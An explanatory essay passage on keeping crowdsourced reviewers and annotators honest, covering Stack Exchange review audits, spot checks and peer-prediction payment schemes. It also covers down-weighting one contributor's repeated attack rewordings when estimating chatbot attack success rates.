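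Some reviewers clicked through without reading. *First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions*, a user's proposal, describes reviewers choosing "No Action Needed" to finish as fast as possible, and suggests that this choice should stop counting towards badges. That change would have given reviewers a reason to find fault with good posts.

The site instead added audits, which are test posts with a known right decision. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's discussion site, an audit might be a deleted spam post, a highly rated answer, or an edit into which a program has inserted random words. The site hides the votes and the author's name. Reviewers who fail get a warning, and those who fail repeatedly can be suspended from reviewing. A passed audit counts towards the review badges, while a failed one leaves the count unchanged.

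If one review in 20 is an audit and half of the audits are bad posts, someone who approves everything will fail about six audits in 250 reviews. Whether failing stops them depends on the penalty. In early 2013, one reviewer received five two-day suspensions in under four weeks and went back to clicking after each one. Stack Exchange, the company that runs the network, says repeat offenders have faced longer suspensions since at least 2016.

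The evidence that audits work is mostly anecdotal. One participant in the site's moderation discussions wrote in 2014 that almost everyone who gamed the queues for badges either stopped or began to review properly after running into audits. Stack Exchange later said it would track how many suspended reviewers returned and how many were suspended again. Those figures would help show whether audits improve reviewers' behavior or only remove them, but Stack Exchange gave no results.

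Bad test posts penalise careful reviewers. On Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, the moderator Chris S reported failure rates above 50% in some areas and thought many of the posts could reasonably have been judged either way. He first wrote that over 90% passed when he graded the decisions by hand, but later removed that figure. In a March 2013 comment included in *Timeline for review test*, he said the system was still in beta, so later audits may have been better.

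Audits also annoy volunteers. In a comment below the Meta Stack Exchange FAQ, one user says they gave up reviewing because they got "stupid and condescending" messages once or twice a day. If most people who quit for this reason were conscientious, the site lost some of its most valuable reviewers.

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that even with audits, honest reviewers often reach different decisions on similar formatting edits. The paper recommends writing clearer guidelines and judging edits by their content and the contributor's editing history instead of by reputation.

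Labelling projects can inspect real work instead of inserting test items. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which relies on people's judgements of videos, the researchers checked a random 20% of each batch and had another annotator redo the whole batch if more than 10% of the checked labels were wrong. In a batch of 100, three errors among the 20 checked labels would be enough. An annotator who gets 5% of labels wrong would have about 8% of batches redone, while one who gets 15% wrong would have about 60% redone. This catches persistent carelessness fairly quickly, but someone has to check a fifth of the work, and the method only works if an inspector can tell whether a label is wrong.

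### Paying people for predicting their peers

Peer prediction needs no known answers. It pays people for reports that are informative about other people's reports. Simply paying for agreement would not work, because everyone could earn the full amount by always choosing the left-hand answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a payment that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For two people choosing between a left and a right answer, it is

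*A* − (*L*₁*L*₂ + *R*₁*R*₂)

where *A* is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and *L* and *R* are the shares of left and right answers that each person chooses on other pairs.

Suppose the better answer is on the left half the time, and careful people pick it 80% of the time. Two careful people agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) and would agree on 50% by chance, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. Someone who always clicks left earns nothing. The table adds a third strategy, choosing the longer answer, for the case where length is unrelated to quality or position.

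| What one person does | Average payment if others judge carefully | Average payment if others choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.18 | 0 |
| Chooses the longer answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always clicks left | 0 | 0 |

Contributors earn the most by judging carefully if their colleagues do, and by choosing the longer answer if their colleagues do that. Everyone earns nearly three times as much when they all choose the longer answer. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium: nobody gains by changing strategy alone, yet the reports contain nothing the organiser wants. People could reach it by colluding, or without communicating at all, since everyone can see which answer is longer. Gao and colleagues prove that no general payment rule based only on contributors' reports can rule out this kind of problem. They also note that people reported honestly in some experiments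 but settled on an uninformative strategy in another.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a version for comparisons. If Ann prefers answer X to answer Y, a third answer, Z, is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. The mechanism therefore rewards Ann if one colleague prefers Z to Y, and penalises her if another prefers Z to X. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy gives a higher reward. One of those assumptions is that each person has only one piece of information about a pair. If people can also see length, choosing the longer answer earns more than honesty here too. When careful people are right 80% of the time on every pair, the averages are 0.67 for choosing the longer answer and 0.24 for honesty. The design can also require up to six times as many comparisons.

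Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees of honesty apply to average scores and assume that each extra point is worth the same to a contributor. If a leaderboard rewards only the top ten, a contributor may prefer a gamble with a lower average score, as in forecasting contests.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for tasks in which people rank several items. Each person's score depends on how many pairs they order the same way as a randomly chosen peer. Under the model's assumptions, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, so it remains the best choice however the organiser converts scores into money. Keeping people honest is harder when they compete for rank, because a dishonest report can also lower the scores of the rivals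 compared with it. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and people's rankings of sushi, but not on labellers competing for rank.

Subtracting chance agreement doesn't protect honest minorities either. As with approval ratings based on agreement, someone who shares a preference with only 30% of people does better by hiding it. Honest answers score an average of −0.2 per pair (0.3 − 0.5), while siding with the majority scores 0.2. The mechanism works when people's own opinions are their best guide to what others think, but not when they know their taste is unusual. OpenAssistant's delayed points, which depended on other volunteers' rankings, could have had a similar effect.

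Gao and colleagues conclude that spot checks alone are better. The organiser checks a random share of pairs against a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. In the example above, suppose careful judgement takes effort worth 0.05 per pair and the evaluator is also right 80% of the time. Checking 28% of pairs makes care worthwhile, because 28% of the 0.18 gain from care is just over 0.05.

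If the organiser uses peer prediction for the unchecked pairs, honest evaluation must also earn at least as much as everyone choosing the longer answer. A careful group earns 0.13 per pair after subtracting effort, while a group that always chooses the longer answer earns 0.50 on every unchecked pair, so the organiser has to check 74% of pairs. Larger payments can't reduce that share below 64%, whereas without peer prediction they reduce the share that needs checking towards zero. The same researchers had used spot checks for three years in a large class with peer grading, and report that they worked well. But spot checks need trusted evaluators, and on questions of taste the organiser would have to decide whose taste to trust.

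### Correcting the data after collection

An organiser who can't prevent distortions can still limit how much one person affects the results. Suppose 100 people each try five different attacks on a chatbot, and 20% of the attacks succeed. One more person submits 500 rewordings of a single attack, and 80% succeed.

| Correction | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% |
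| Cap of 20 attempts per person | 520 | 22.3% |
| Cap of five attempts per person | 505 | 20.6% |
| All the rewordings count as one attempt | 501 | 20.1% |

A cap of five attempts per person almost removes the distortion. The organiser should choose the five at random, because keeping each person's best five would inflate the rate. Giving every person equal weight also produces 20.6% and uses all the data, but in a more uneven crowd it would let someone with one lucky attempt count as much as someone with hundreds of varied ones. A cap of 20 is a reasonable compromise in such a crowd. Neither method works if one person can open many accounts. A cap of five would have left the rate at 50% if the 500 rewordings had come from 100 accounts with five each.

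These corrections suit estimates of how often attacks succeed. An organiser who wants a list of flaws should keep every attempt, since the 500th might reveal a new one. Caps also don't correct a bias that most contributors share. If 80 of 100 labellers favour longer answers because they are in a hurry, weighting all 100 equally preserves that bias.

Removing careless people altogether can change the results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of filter matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people really think. Dropping the same number of people at random would also flip some close verdicts, and it would be useful to compare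 how many. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that inconsistent answers may reflect weak preferences, which deserve less weight but not necessarily none.

Researchers differ on how strictly to screen annotators. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) required annotators to explain their choices in writing. An AI model flagged vague explanations, people reviewed the annotators it flagged most often, and the researchers deleted all the work of those they judged to be poor. Anthropic was less strict in 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers banned a few very poor workers but did not filter the rest by agreement, because they hoped that varied data would be about as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully checked set. This looser approach keeps the answers of honest annotators with minority views, but it also keeps more careless work. The stricter approach relies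 on explanations that an annotator could ask a chatbot to write.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact copies, which were identified with digital fingerprints in the indirect prompt injection contest. In the ultrasound study, similarity was measured as distance on the screen. If one person drew two lines close together, the researchers could keep the one nearer to other people's lines. Attacks on a chatbot have no such obvious measure, because two prompts may share almost every word but exploit different weaknesses, or share no words but use the same trick.

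Rewarding novelty depends on the same judgement, but it can also change what people submit. If the first version of an attack earns ten points and each further version earns half as much as the one before, 500 versions earn just under 20 points in total, instead of the 5,000 they would earn at ten points each. Three different attacks earn 30. The person with 500 rewordings would have had little reason to write more than two or three. But contributors would gain by disguising repeats, and a strange but harmless flaw could earn more than a second example of a dangerous one.

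LLMail-Inject's falling task values meant that nobody had to judge how similar the attacks were, but they gave teams no reason to find new ways of solving a task. The rule applied to every team, so the contest can't show how much it increased the variety of attacks compared with fixed points.
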